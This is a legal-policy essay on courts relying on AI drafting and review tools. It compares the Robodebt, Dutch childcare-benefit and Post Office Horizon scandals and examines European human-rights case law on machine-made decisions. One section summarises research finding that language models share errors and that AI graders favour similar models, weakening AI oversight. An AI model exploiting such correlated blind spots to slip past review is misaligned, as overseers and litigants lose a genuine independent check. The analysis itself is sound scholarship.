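The Los Angeles Times reports that the Michigan Supreme Court, the state's highest court, has used an AI tool called Learned Hand since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in criminal and civil cases. The court refuses most such applications, usually in a short order. If the tool's summary leaves out an applicant's best point, the court may refuse the application without giving reasons that the applicant could answer. Staff tested the tool on past cases and compared the results with the court's own work, but Learned Hand (2025) did not give the findings when it announced the contract.

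The company also says trial courts in ten states use its program. It does not name the states, so there is no public evidence that trial judges and appeal judges have used it on the same case.

Courts can depend on the same AI even if they don't buy the same product. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) is a ten-phase guide for judges who use generative AI, mainly in appeals. Its examples of suitable commercial tools are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Learned Hand combines models from the same three companies. An appeal judge in California who followed the guide could be checking a Learned Hand draft with a model closely related to the one that wrote it.

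Under the guide, the judge first reads the briefs and the record without AI. The program then prepares a memo without conclusions, and the judge tests whether the program has understood the case. The guide suggests prompting it for the strongest argument supporting the trial court's ruling, and then for the opposite position. Drafting starts only after the court has chosen its direction. Near the end, a person checks that the record supports every factual statement.

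The pair of prompts is a sensible guard against a one-sided answer, but not against a factual error that both arguments share. If the program has mistaken the log for one about the right road, the argument for the trial court will rely on the inspection, and the counterargument will probably say that one visit in two days was not enough. Both arguments would then accept the mistake. The judge's reading at the start and the check at the end could expose it, but these are also the slowest steps, so a busy judge would be most tempted to shorten them. The guide is one judge's advice and is not binding. Schlegel also warns that commercial tools may struggle with large records, and aims the guide at smaller rulings made while a case is still going on rather than at appeals after a full trial.

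*Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports on a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges. More than 60% had used one of a set of popular AI tools at least once in their judicial work, and about 22% used AI daily or weekly.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how often regular AI users handle a case at both levels. Three judges normally decide a federal appeal. If 22% of trial judges and 22% of appeal judges are regular users, about 53% of appeal panels (1 − 0.78³) would include at least one. The trial judge would also be a regular user in 22% of those cases, so both levels would include one in roughly 12% of appeals. The true figure could be well above or below that, because the sample of 112 is small and judges who like AI may have been keener to answer. Regular users may also have used AI only on other cases, or only to tidy a paragraph.

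Two of the judges in Wu's report work quite differently. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida trial court, describes taking a draft and adding facts and case law. Both say they do not let AI decide.

Even with Rodriguez's approach, both judges could miss the same evidence. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the program to find statements that appear discriminatory. If the program overlooks a remark on page 212 of a deposition, the judge may never read it. The claimant's lawyer can protect against this by pointing to the remark on appeal. But a claimant without a lawyer may have searched the transcript with a similar program, and an appeal judge who asks the same question will probably get a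 similar list.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Evidence on language models suggests that requiring appeal judges to use another company's model would reduce the problem less than a court might hope.

Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

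Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that a model grading other models' answers tends to give higher marks to models that resemble it. An appeal court's software might therefore rate a judgment as well reasoned partly because a similar model drafted it.

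Neither study used court files, and both tested models older than the ones courts can buy in late 2026. An agreement rate of 60% on test questions cannot be used directly as ρ, because the formula describes judges rather than programs, and a judge who reads the log can keep a program's error out of the judgment. Still, the studies undermine the assumption that two vendors provide two independent readings.

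Software can also make review more independent. A program doesn't get tired, and it may catch a wrong date that two judges overlooked. If the first judge decides unaided and the appeal court then runs a program over the judgment, the judge and the program could miss fewer of the same errors than two judges would, and fewer than 34 of the 100 errors might survive. This benefit comes from the difference between the person and the program, so it disappears if the first judge has already relied on the program.

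### Clerks, and whether reviewing is judging

The Los Angeles court's comparison of AI with clerks has some force. Nobody says that a litigant was denied a human judge because a clerk wrote the draft, so defenders of AI drafting can fairly ask why a program should be different.

*Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026) describes a retired Los Angeles judge's experience with both good and bad research attorneys. He could train them, ignore them or have them reassigned. He threw away some of their memos because he "didn't need a third bad brief", and his last research attorney learned to work from the judge's viewpoints. On this account, a clerk's draft is safe because the judge knows the clerk and has learned when to distrust the work.

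That argument is only partly convincing. A judge can also learn a program's weak points, and Schlegel's guide tells judges to keep a record of them. An attorney who works as an extension of one judge will share that judge's blind spots, so she is not much of a check on him either.

The stronger difference concerns the appeal. Kralik's attorney worked for Kralik, and the appeal judges had other clerks with different training and blind spots, so her mistakes stayed in his courtroom. Kralik asks whether anyone wants a programming error to "permeate an entire trial court", and the same error could recur on appeal if the appeal court used the same models. He also quotes Klapper's hope that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California, and equal treatment is a real benefit. But when two trial judges read the same rule differently, an appeal court can see from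 the conflict that one of them may be wrong. A shared program would remove many of those conflicts, whether or not its reading was right.

Human courts have also accepted some shared dependence. Since the early 1970s, most US Supreme Court justices have belonged to a pool in which one clerk reads each request for an appeal and writes a memo for the whole pool. If the clerk misses something important, several justices may miss it too. The pool resembles Michigan's use of Learned Hand more closely than an ordinary clerk does, and it weakens the claim that software creates an entirely new problem. However, different clerks write different memos, and a few justices have stayed outside the pool and had their own clerks read the requests.

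Briggs agrees "only up to a point" with Vos's description of AI as just a tool. He imagines a system that works through a whole case, reaches a decision and writes the first draft of the reasons, with a judge who approves the system's plan and reviews the draft. He asks whether this would meet the public's expectation of a human judge.

Formally, the litigant gets a human judge, because a person can refuse the draft and is responsible for the result. Kralik argues that California law demands more, since it requires judges to be qualified lawyers and gives them a duty to hear and decide cases. But a rule about who may be a judge does not specify how much of the file that judge must read.

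A more useful test is whether the person who signed would have noticed a wrong decision. A judge who knows the evidence would notice, even if a clerk or a program wrote every word, but a judge who has read only the draft would catch only the errors that show on the page. An appeal can catch the rest if the appeal judge examines the evidence. If the appeal judge instead reads a program's summary of the file, two judges will have decided Mrs Pell's case without looking at the log.

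## What happened when courts reviewed automated government decisions

If the appeal judge opens the log, Mrs Pell gets her £600. Her neighbours who hit the same pothole and received the same refusal still get nothing unless the city also fixes its records and reopens their claims. Correcting one case is much easier than stopping an error that repeats across thousands, and even a very careful judge may correct only the case under appeal.

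Suppose a program issues 10,000 refusals and 4,000 of them are wrong for the same reason. If 2% of the people wrongly refused appeal and the judge catches every error, 80 people win and the other 3,920 remain wrongly refused. If the judge catches only half the errors, 40 people win. Doubling the judge's detection rate therefore raises the share of errors corrected from 1% to 2%. A single ruling that made the agency recheck its files could correct nearly all of them.

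Governments were using software on this scale well before courts began drafting judgments with it. Three affairs, in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, ended in official inquiries, and in each the people affected had been going to courts or tribunals for years. No judge in these affairs signed a machine's draft judgment, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of routine approval.

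### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt". According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the later inquiry written by the banking regulator APRA, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging.

An Australian's benefit depends on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The software spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

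A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$13,000 in total, then stop work and claim a student benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The software averages her earnings over the whole year and assumes that she earned A$500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300, she appears to have been overpaid by A$100 in each fortnight she claimed. She then receives a demand for A$1,300 that she does not owe.

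Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. But Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. The method works particularly badly for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, about 20,000 a year. Under Robodebt, the department sent out about 20,000 letters a week and left the recipients to explain the mismatch, if necessary with payslips from years before.

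Anyone who disputed a debt could eventually take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed each case afresh and did not have to defer to the software's figure. From 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, according to an answer Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, gave parliament, reproduced in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in several 2017 cases that the department had to prove a debt, and that a yearly average did not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. The student in the example could win on that argument without knowing anything about the software.

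These tribunal members asked where the figure came from and rejected it. The department accepted the results in the individual cases but changed nothing else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging.

If the department thought the tribunal was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the case and the ruling would have been public, but it chose not to. The first tier did not publish its decisions on benefits, and a person who had just won there had no reason to appeal. The losing department therefore controlled whether anybody else would hear about the ruling. The inquiry found that this shielded the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, from the bad publicity that would have followed if the public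 had known the content and number of the decisions. It also meant the next student with an averaged debt had to work out the winning argument alone.

Heavy public criticism, which had begun by the end of 2016, did not stop the scheme either. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. That month it also conceded a test case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court, whose judgments are public. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes the settlement of the class action that followed as one of the biggest ever against the national government. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

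The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on 7 July 2023. In a passage reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes describes dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal foundation. She also lists the tribunal among the checks and balances that had failed to present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

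That is accurate about the outcome but a little unfair to the tribunal, which could cancel a debt but not the scheme. The department also didn't need a tribunal to learn of the problem. Shorten said the department's initial legal advice, before the scheme began, was that the plan did not accord with the legislation. He was attacking his political opponents, but the inquiry's findings support him on this point.

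Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions. They include a system for bringing important decisions to the department's attention and another for publishing decisions on benefits. Publication is probably the stronger remedy, because other claimants can then cite a ruling even if the department ignores it. But it won't help people who never appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia warned after the report that debt letters still gave little information about how the debt arose, and people who cannot tell how the department calculated a debt have little reason to suspect that it is wrong.

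### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A benefits office within the Dutch tax administration pays eligible parents a childcare benefit in advance. During the 2010s the office wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay entire years of benefits. The government has since recognised tens of thousands of them as victims.

From 2013 a model gave applications a risk score, and the office used the scores to choose which ones an official would check. The model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. Officials then asked for documents, stopped payments and claimed money back. The software therefore had a narrower role in the affair than people often suggest when they say an algorithm accused families of fraud.

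Other families came under suspicion because anti-fraud staff were investigating their childminding agency. In a debate during the 2019–20 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member counted 170 such investigations. A committee led by former minister Piet Hein Donner had examined one of them, into an Eindhoven agency, and concluded that the tax administration had acted out of tunnel vision for years.

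The size of the demands came from the office's reading of the Childcare Act, not from the model or the anti-fraud staff. Van de Beeten and Van de Beeten (2021), in *Driemaal is geen scheepsrecht*, call this reading the "all-or-nothing" approach. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the whole benefit. Suppose a year of childcare cost €14,000, of which the benefit covered €12,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents could document all but €200 of their share, the office still demanded the full €12,000 back.

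Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that the Council applied the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019. Appeals are supposed to make the law consistent, and here they did so by applying the same harsh rule to everyone. A district judge could check every receipt in the example, see that only €200 was missing and still uphold the demand for €12,000, because the highest court had said this was the law.

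Some of the office's own staff had noticed the problem. In 2013 officials concluded that it was disproportionate to refuse a whole year's benefit over the smallest shortfall, but their plan to change the practice was not carried out. In March 2017, after the Council had ruled against the office in one family's case, which was connected with one of the fraud investigations, a legal coordinator at the office wrote a highly critical memo about what had happened. The office did not act on the memo for the other parents, so the ruling changed little for them, as with Robodebt.

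The Council changed course on 23 October 2019. *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*, by Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues, explains that the Council now required the office to act proportionately both when setting the benefit and when claiming it back. The Council said it wanted a better balance between preventing abuse and protecting people's legitimate interests. In the example, the office could no longer claim €12,000 without considering whether a €200 gap justified it. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the decision would affect hundreds of cases still before the courts.

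Parliament had not amended the Childcare Act to bring this about, which is strong evidence that the Act had left room for a milder reading and that its text alone had not required the Council's strict rulings in earlier years. Still, the strict reading was defensible. Judges are supposed to apply a statute even when they dislike the result, and politicians at the time were demanding tough action on benefit fraud. A court that softened every harsh rule would soon be accused of making law.

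In December 2020 a parliamentary committee accused the administrative courts of neglecting their task of protecting individual citizens. Within weeks, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who presided over the Council's judicial division, replied that it was decidedly unusual for a committee of parliament to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court (Van Ettekoven, 2021).

By the end of that year, after reviewing its own rulings under the guidance of an outside committee, the Council largely agreed with its critics. In a letter of 19 November, which appears in Raad van State's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), it told parliament that it could and should have changed its strict line earlier. The district courts published their own review in October 2021 and acknowledged that they had followed the Council's line for too long. Courts rarely admit such mistakes, which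 makes these admissions more credible than the same criticism from a politician.

The reviews mostly concern how judges read the law, but the risk model caused a further problem that appeals were badly suited to reveal. For example, two families might each have a €200 gap in their receipts. The model flags the family without Dutch nationality, an official checks it, and the office demands €12,000. Nobody checks the other family. If the flagged family appeals, the judge can see that a receipt is missing but not why the office looked for it. The decision may be correct under the rule in force. The discrimination becomes visible only when somebody compares the families the office checked with those it didn't, and an appeal about one family doesn't include that comparison.

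### Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system in British Post Office branches, was built by the technology company now called Fujitsu. When it showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, often demanded repayment, and in many cases prosecuted. Horizon supplied the evidence but made none of the decisions. People chose to bring the charges, and courts convicted, often after a guilty plea. These prosecutions show how courts treat a machine's output when a respected institution relies on it.

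According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. Only 90 had been convicted in the 11 years before that, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Either subpostmasters had suddenly become much less honest or something was wrong with the system. An ordinary criminal trial gave the court little chance to ask which, because each judge saw only one subpostmaster and one shortfall.

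English law made the system's figures hard to question. Courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti set out these conditions in the House of Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

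The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. In *Evidence from computers*, the barrister Stephen Mason quotes its view that the section served "no useful purpose" and that courts could rely instead on the older presumption that "mechanical instruments" are in order. The Commission did not expect this to burden defendants too heavily. Mason thinks that in practice it reversed the burden of proof, because a defendant now had to show why the court should not trust the computer.

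Mason opens with an example of how a computer record can mislead. James Christie, who writes about software failures, bought a fish supper at the Harbour Café in Girvan, Scotland. His bank statement showed him at the Harbourside Café in Lynmouth, Devon, 450 miles away. If the police had accused him of something in Devon that evening, a court would have started by presuming that the statement was right.

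Subpostmasters could see that the figures in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, did not match their cash, but they could not examine the system to find out why. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told the jury at her trial in 2010 that Horizon might be at fault. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* argues that defendants like her could not rebut the legal presumption that the computer was working correctly, because Horizon's bugs were not visible to its users. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform of the law on computer evidence.

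The presumption may have mattered less than this suggests. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published on the Post Office Scandal website, says that nobody is known to have quoted the presumption in any case against a subpostmaster. A court can rely on an assumption without mentioning it, particularly one that most lawyers share. But the Post Office also had engineers' evidence that Horizon was sound, and it did not tell defendants about faults it knew of. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, largely because of the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose.

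Section 69 might not have saved many of the defendants, because courts had applied it leniently. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could give evidence that they were working properly. By that standard, a Fujitsu engineer could presumably have vouched for Horizon, and the trial would have gone on much as before. Requiring the prosecution to assert that its system works is useful mainly if the defence can test that claim against the error logs.

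Subpostmasters got that access only through a civil case. Alan Bates and more than 500 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls. Most of the convictions stood until May 2024, when Parliament quashed them by statute instead of waiting for hundreds of separate appeals.

Even a perfect criminal appeals process would not have helped most of the people harmed. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, roughly fifteen times the number of convictions, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Many of the people without convictions had covered shortfalls with their own money, and no court had examined the figures.

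### Reform of the computer presumption

The government's call for evidence on the presumption ran from January to April 2025. Nearly a year later, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Keen of Elie complained for the opposition that the government had had long enough to consider the matter. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, had spoken in February 2026 of bringing it to a "logical conclusion".

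Chakrabarti first proposed simply restoring section 69. She withdrew that amendment in February 2026 and proposed a redrafted one in March. By then the minister, Baroness Levitt, seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, but warned that much would depend on the details, according to the debate in Westminster Brief. No such change appears to have been announced since, and the government that asked for the evidence has left office. The presumption therefore seems to still be in force in late 2026.

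Ministers have a practical reason to be careful, because nearly every prosecution now includes computer evidence, such as a phone record or a breath test, and trials would slow down if the prosecution had to prove each time that the machine worked. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, replied with a list of other countries' rules that Levitt herself had sent him. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He observed that criminal justice still functioned in these countries. That is a good answer to the worry about delay, though it doesn't show that their courts find more faulty computers.

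In another extract from Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, an independent member, asked the harder question of how somebody can dispute a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. Neither the old rule nor the present one deals with this. Arbuthnot also asked whether the reform would apply to civil courts. If it does not, Mrs Pell could still face a presumption that the city's inspection system was working when it recorded a visit to Mill Lane.

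Lord Beamish told the same debate that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a program that branches used before Horizon, even though the government had agreed to compensate the people affected. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into other systems that predate Horizon. Courts have trouble with their own software as well. Solicitors Journal refers to the cover-up of an IT fault in the courts service for England and Wales that caused evidence to be lost, be overwritten or appear lost. A judge can read every page of an affected file and still miss a document that would have changed the outcome.

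### How the causes differ

Trust in a machine is one of four explanations for these failures. Reviewers may also have trusted the authority that used the machine, the law may have required the result, or somebody may have lacked information.

| Possible cause | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the machine | Tribunal members rejected its figures | Small, since software only chose whom to check | Large, with a legal presumption behind it |
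| Trust in the authority | Small at the tribunal | Large, as courts kept to the tax office's reading | Large, as the Post Office vouched for its system |
| The law itself | On the side of the claimants | Strict as the highest court read it | Put the burden on defendants |
| Missing information | Other claimants could not see the rulings | Parents could not see the risk scores | Defendants could not see known faults |

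Horizon is the strongest support for the concern, because courts accepted a computer's records for years while people kept telling them the records were wrong. But it is difficult to say how much automation bias contributed. Juries might also have believed a national institution over a shopkeeper if the records had been on paper. The Post Office also withheld evidence that would have given a sceptical judge grounds to doubt the records.

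In the Dutch affair, judges upheld unjust demands mainly because of how the highest court read a statute. They would probably have done the same if a clerk had picked the files at random. The affair still shows how long a court can keep approving the same error once approval has become routine, although here the routine was following legal precedent.

Robodebt counts against the simplest version of the concern, that reviewers will routinely approve the machine's decisions. Some reviewers examined the decisions independently and reported the error early, but the scheme continued for about three more years. A court whose judges caught every planted error in a test could still fail in this way if nobody had to apply their rulings to similar cases.

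These are among the worst known cases, and they became known because the protection of an appeal failed so badly. They don't show how often courts catch faulty software, because an agency that quietly fixes its program after losing an appeal attracts no inquiry. Courts also sometimes stop a whole system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. Campaign groups had challenged the system as a whole, so the judges did not have to wait for a wronged person to prove that a particular score was false.

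The subpostmasters' civil case succeeded for a related reason. With more than 500 claimants, the lawyers could afford experts, demand the error logs and compare branches. People who challenge government software individually can rarely do this. Baroness Hamwee recalled in the March debate that a witness had told a Lords committee such systems use "high-volume data that is mostly about poor people". A driver with a £600 claim is also unlikely to hire an expert. But if forty drivers challenged their refusals at the same hearing, somebody would probably notice that they had all hit a pothole on the same road, which the inspector had supposedly found in good condition.

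## Whether a human appeal makes a machine's decision lawful

One of those drivers might argue that software should never have decided the claims at all. The usual reply is that anyone who dislikes the software's decision can appeal to a human judge, and that a fair hearing on appeal makes up for whatever the first decision lacked. Under European human rights law, a later hearing can make up for flaws in some first decisions, but probably not in a court's own judgment.

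Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries including the UK, gives everyone a right to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It covers criminal charges and disputes about civil rights, including most claims for compensation. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a country has violated Article 6.

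### When a later court can make up for the first decision

The argument that an appeal can cure flaws in how a decision was first made goes back to a case brought by two Belgian doctors whom the country's medical association had disciplined. The association's Appeals Council heard their cases in private, and the Court of Cassation then heard their appeals in public. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights held that a professional body that falls short of Article 6 may decide first, as long as a court with "full jurisdiction" can then review its decision. That court must itself meet Article 6 and be able to decide the disputed questions of both fact and law.

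The doctors won because neither body had held a full review in public. The Appeals Council could examine every aspect of the case, but it sat in private. The Court of Cassation could not re-examine the facts or consider whether the penalty was proportionate to the misconduct.

This rule helps the city if its compensation scheme makes the first decision. Neither the city nor its software is a tribunal, but Article 6 doesn't require one at that stage. Mrs Pell must be able to take the dispute afterwards to a court that can decide which Mill Lane the inspector visited.

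Twelve years later the Strasbourg court accepted a much narrower review in *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995). A local council had ordered Bryan to demolish two buildings, and a planning inspector rejected most of his appeal. He then went to the High Court, which could correct legal mistakes but could not replace the inspector's view of the merits with its own. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found this sufficient because the inspector had followed a fair, court-like procedure and Bryan no longer disputed the basic facts. The remaining issues were mostly about planning policy, which courts across Europe commonly leave to specialists.

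A city could cite *Bryan* to defend a narrow review of its software's refusals. But a program that matches a claim against a log holds no hearing, so the careful first stage is missing. Mrs Pell's dispute is also entirely about a fact, which makes her case look more like *Tsfayo v. United Kingdom* (2006). There, a council's review board, which included councillors, disbelieved a woman's explanation for claiming housing benefit late, and the High Court could not decide for itself whether she was telling the truth. The Strasbourg court found a breach because the question was a simple factual one that required no expertise. The distinction is not always clear, however, since in *Ali v. United Kingdom* (2015) the court accepted a similarly limited review of a homelessness decision that turned partly on whether the applicant had received a letter.

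Even a review as narrow as Bryan's could help Mrs Pell if the log was clearly for a different road from the one in the city's finding, because the High Court could quash a finding that the evidence was incapable of supporting. But if the log reads only "Mill Lane, by the school", the court could not overturn the city's reading of it, and she would need a judge who can find the facts afresh.

### When the first decision comes from a court

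In 1979 a criminal court in Oudenaarde, Belgium, convicted a Mr De Cubber. One of its three judges, Mr Pilate, had earlier investigated the same case and ordered De Cubber's detention. The Belgian government argued that this didn't matter because only the appeal court in Ghent, whose impartiality nobody questioned, had to meet Article 6.

*De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) rejected that argument. Article 6 is primarily about courts of first instance and does not require a country to have appeal courts. Countries create several levels of court to strengthen people's protection, so it would be odd if having a higher court entitled the lower one to offer less. The doctors' case had involved a professional body outside the ordinary court system, and the judges refused to extend the same leniency to "a proper court".

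This is a problem for the arrangement in which a small claims court's software issues the judgment and Mrs Pell can appeal to a human judge. If the software is not an independent and impartial tribunal, the breach occurs when it issues the judgment, and being able to appeal does not undo that breach.

*De Cubber* accepts that a higher court can sometimes repair an earlier breach. In that case, the problem was who sat on the first court, and the appeal court had not quashed the whole judgment for that reason. An appeal judge could presumably repair the breach in a machine's judgment by setting the judgment aside because a machine issued it, then hearing the case from the start. But a judge who did this for Mrs Pell would have to do it for everyone who asked, and the software would no longer be deciding contested cases.

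The Belgian government also argued that its courts were overworked. Caseloads in courts like Oudenaarde's had more than doubled since 1970 with no increase in judges. The Strasbourg court replied that countries must organise their legal systems to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. A government that turned to AI because of a backlog should expect the same reply.

No known Strasbourg judgment applies these cases to a machine, and *De Cubber* was about a criminal trial before a human judge with conflicting roles. But its reasoning covers ordinary courts generally, so the analogy is fairly strong.

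A government could try to avoid *De Cubber* by moving the software from the court to an administrative office. The office would issue the decision, and anybody who objected would get a first-instance hearing in court. The European Court of Human Rights already allows officials to impose fines for minor offences on this basis, and the German payment order works in a similar way for debts. This is probably the safest legal route to automated decisions. The move makes a difference if the judge owes the office's decision no deference and the objector doesn't have to identify an error in it. If the judge does defer, the hearing protects Mrs Pell no better than an appeal did.

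### A judge who could decide but only approves

A judge who signs 1,000 decisions a week may have all the powers that *Albert and Le Compte* requires without using any of them. *Terra Woningen v. Netherlands* (1996) suggests that having the power is not enough. A Dutch judge deciding a rent dispute about a flat on polluted land could have examined how dangerous the pollution was, but treated a provincial authority's finding as settled. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach because the judge had given up the power to decide a crucial fact.

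A judge who treats the software's finding about the inspection as settled does much the same as the Dutch court that relied on the authority's finding, so a reviewer who only approves should fail the test. This would be hard to prove, because a signed draft would not reveal such reliance, whereas the Dutch court stated it openly in its judgment.

In *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), a judge had said during deliberations that he had not had time to read all the papers. The European Court of Human Rights confirmed that a tribunal must properly examine the parties' arguments and evidence, but found no violation because it was not persuaded that the judges had failed to do so. Mrs Pell's only evidence is a signature, which is much weaker than that judge's admission.

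Mrs Pell has a better argument based on *De Cubber*. The Strasbourg court presumed that Judge Pilate was personally impartial and saw no evidence that he wasn't. It still found a breach, because the way the Belgian court was organised gave De Cubber legitimate grounds to doubt its impartiality. One was that Pilate might have formed an opinion during a secret investigation before the hearing. A judge who first reads a draft that the parties cannot see is in a somewhat similar position. Mrs Pell could also point to a weekly target that leaves 2.4 minutes for each case, rather than try to prove how the judge handled hers. Her argument would extend *De Cubber*, which concerned bias, to cover inattention.

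### Could software be a tribunal?

None of this matters if the software itself qualifies as an Article 6 tribunal. In *What a Difference a Year Makes* (2025), a speech to a legal technology conference, Vos said of this idea, "Some think so, but many more think not". By August 2026, he thought that an AI can probably never be an independent and impartial tribunal, though he acknowledged that some disagree. He added that, whatever Article 6 means, the right to a human judge is so entrenched in the British constitution that only legislation could change it.

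The other side starts from the fact that Article 6 does not contain the word "human". The American law professor Aziz Huq makes the best argument for this side in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argues that many common objections to machine decisions, such as hidden reasoning and bias, also apply to people. Instead of a right to a human decision, he would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. On this view, a program that has passed rigorous tests might treat Mrs Pell more fairly than a judge who has two minutes for her case.

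*Bryan* creates a problem for this position. The planning inspector did not count as independent because a minister could take a case away from him at any time, even though ministers rarely used that power. Whoever can update a court's software can change how it decides every case, so a ministry or a vendor with that power would raise the same doubt about independence. Parliament could solve this by passing a law that puts the updates under judges' control.

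*Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) is a harder obstacle because it describes a tribunal as, by its nature, composed of judges chosen for technical competence and moral integrity. An auditor can test a program's competence, but it is hard to say what a program's moral integrity would be. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley relies instead on human dignity, which she reads as including protection from dehumanisation. Her argument would hold even if software made fewer mistakes than any judge. However, a three-year wait for a human judge may also leave a claimant feeling that the court has not respected her dignity.

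Vos is probably right about current law. Huq's argument, which concerns the United States, is mainly about what the law should protect.

### Consent instead of an appeal

Vos would let machines decide only for people who agree, though his emphasis has shifted over time. At first he insisted on an appeal to a human judge. *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK* (Montgomery, 2023) reported that he also wanted the parties to know which decisions machines take. In a 2025 speech, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, he said a human appeal would make automated awards of damages "even more attractive". In 2026 he required free and fully informed consent, and left open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. If *De Cubber* applies to machines, consent is a sounder legal basis than a human appeal, because people can give up some of their rights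 under Article 6.

People who waive a Convention right must do so freely. *Albert and Le Compte* held that a doctor could waive a public hearing if he did so freely and unequivocally, but that people cannot waive some other Convention rights at all. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted sports arbitration, because refusing would have ended her professional career.

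If a court offers Mrs Pell the software's decision today or a judge's in two years, she loses only time by choosing the judge, so her choice is freer than Pechstein's. But the choice becomes less free as the wait for a judge grows, and the government largely controls that wait. According to Local Government Lawyer, Vos predicted in April 2026 that the parties' acceptance of machine decisions "will rapidly become automatic". Their consent could then be as routine as the judge's approval. Mrs Pell's consent would also not be fully informed unless the court could tell her how often its software gets claims like hers wrong.

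### Signatures that don't count in data protection law

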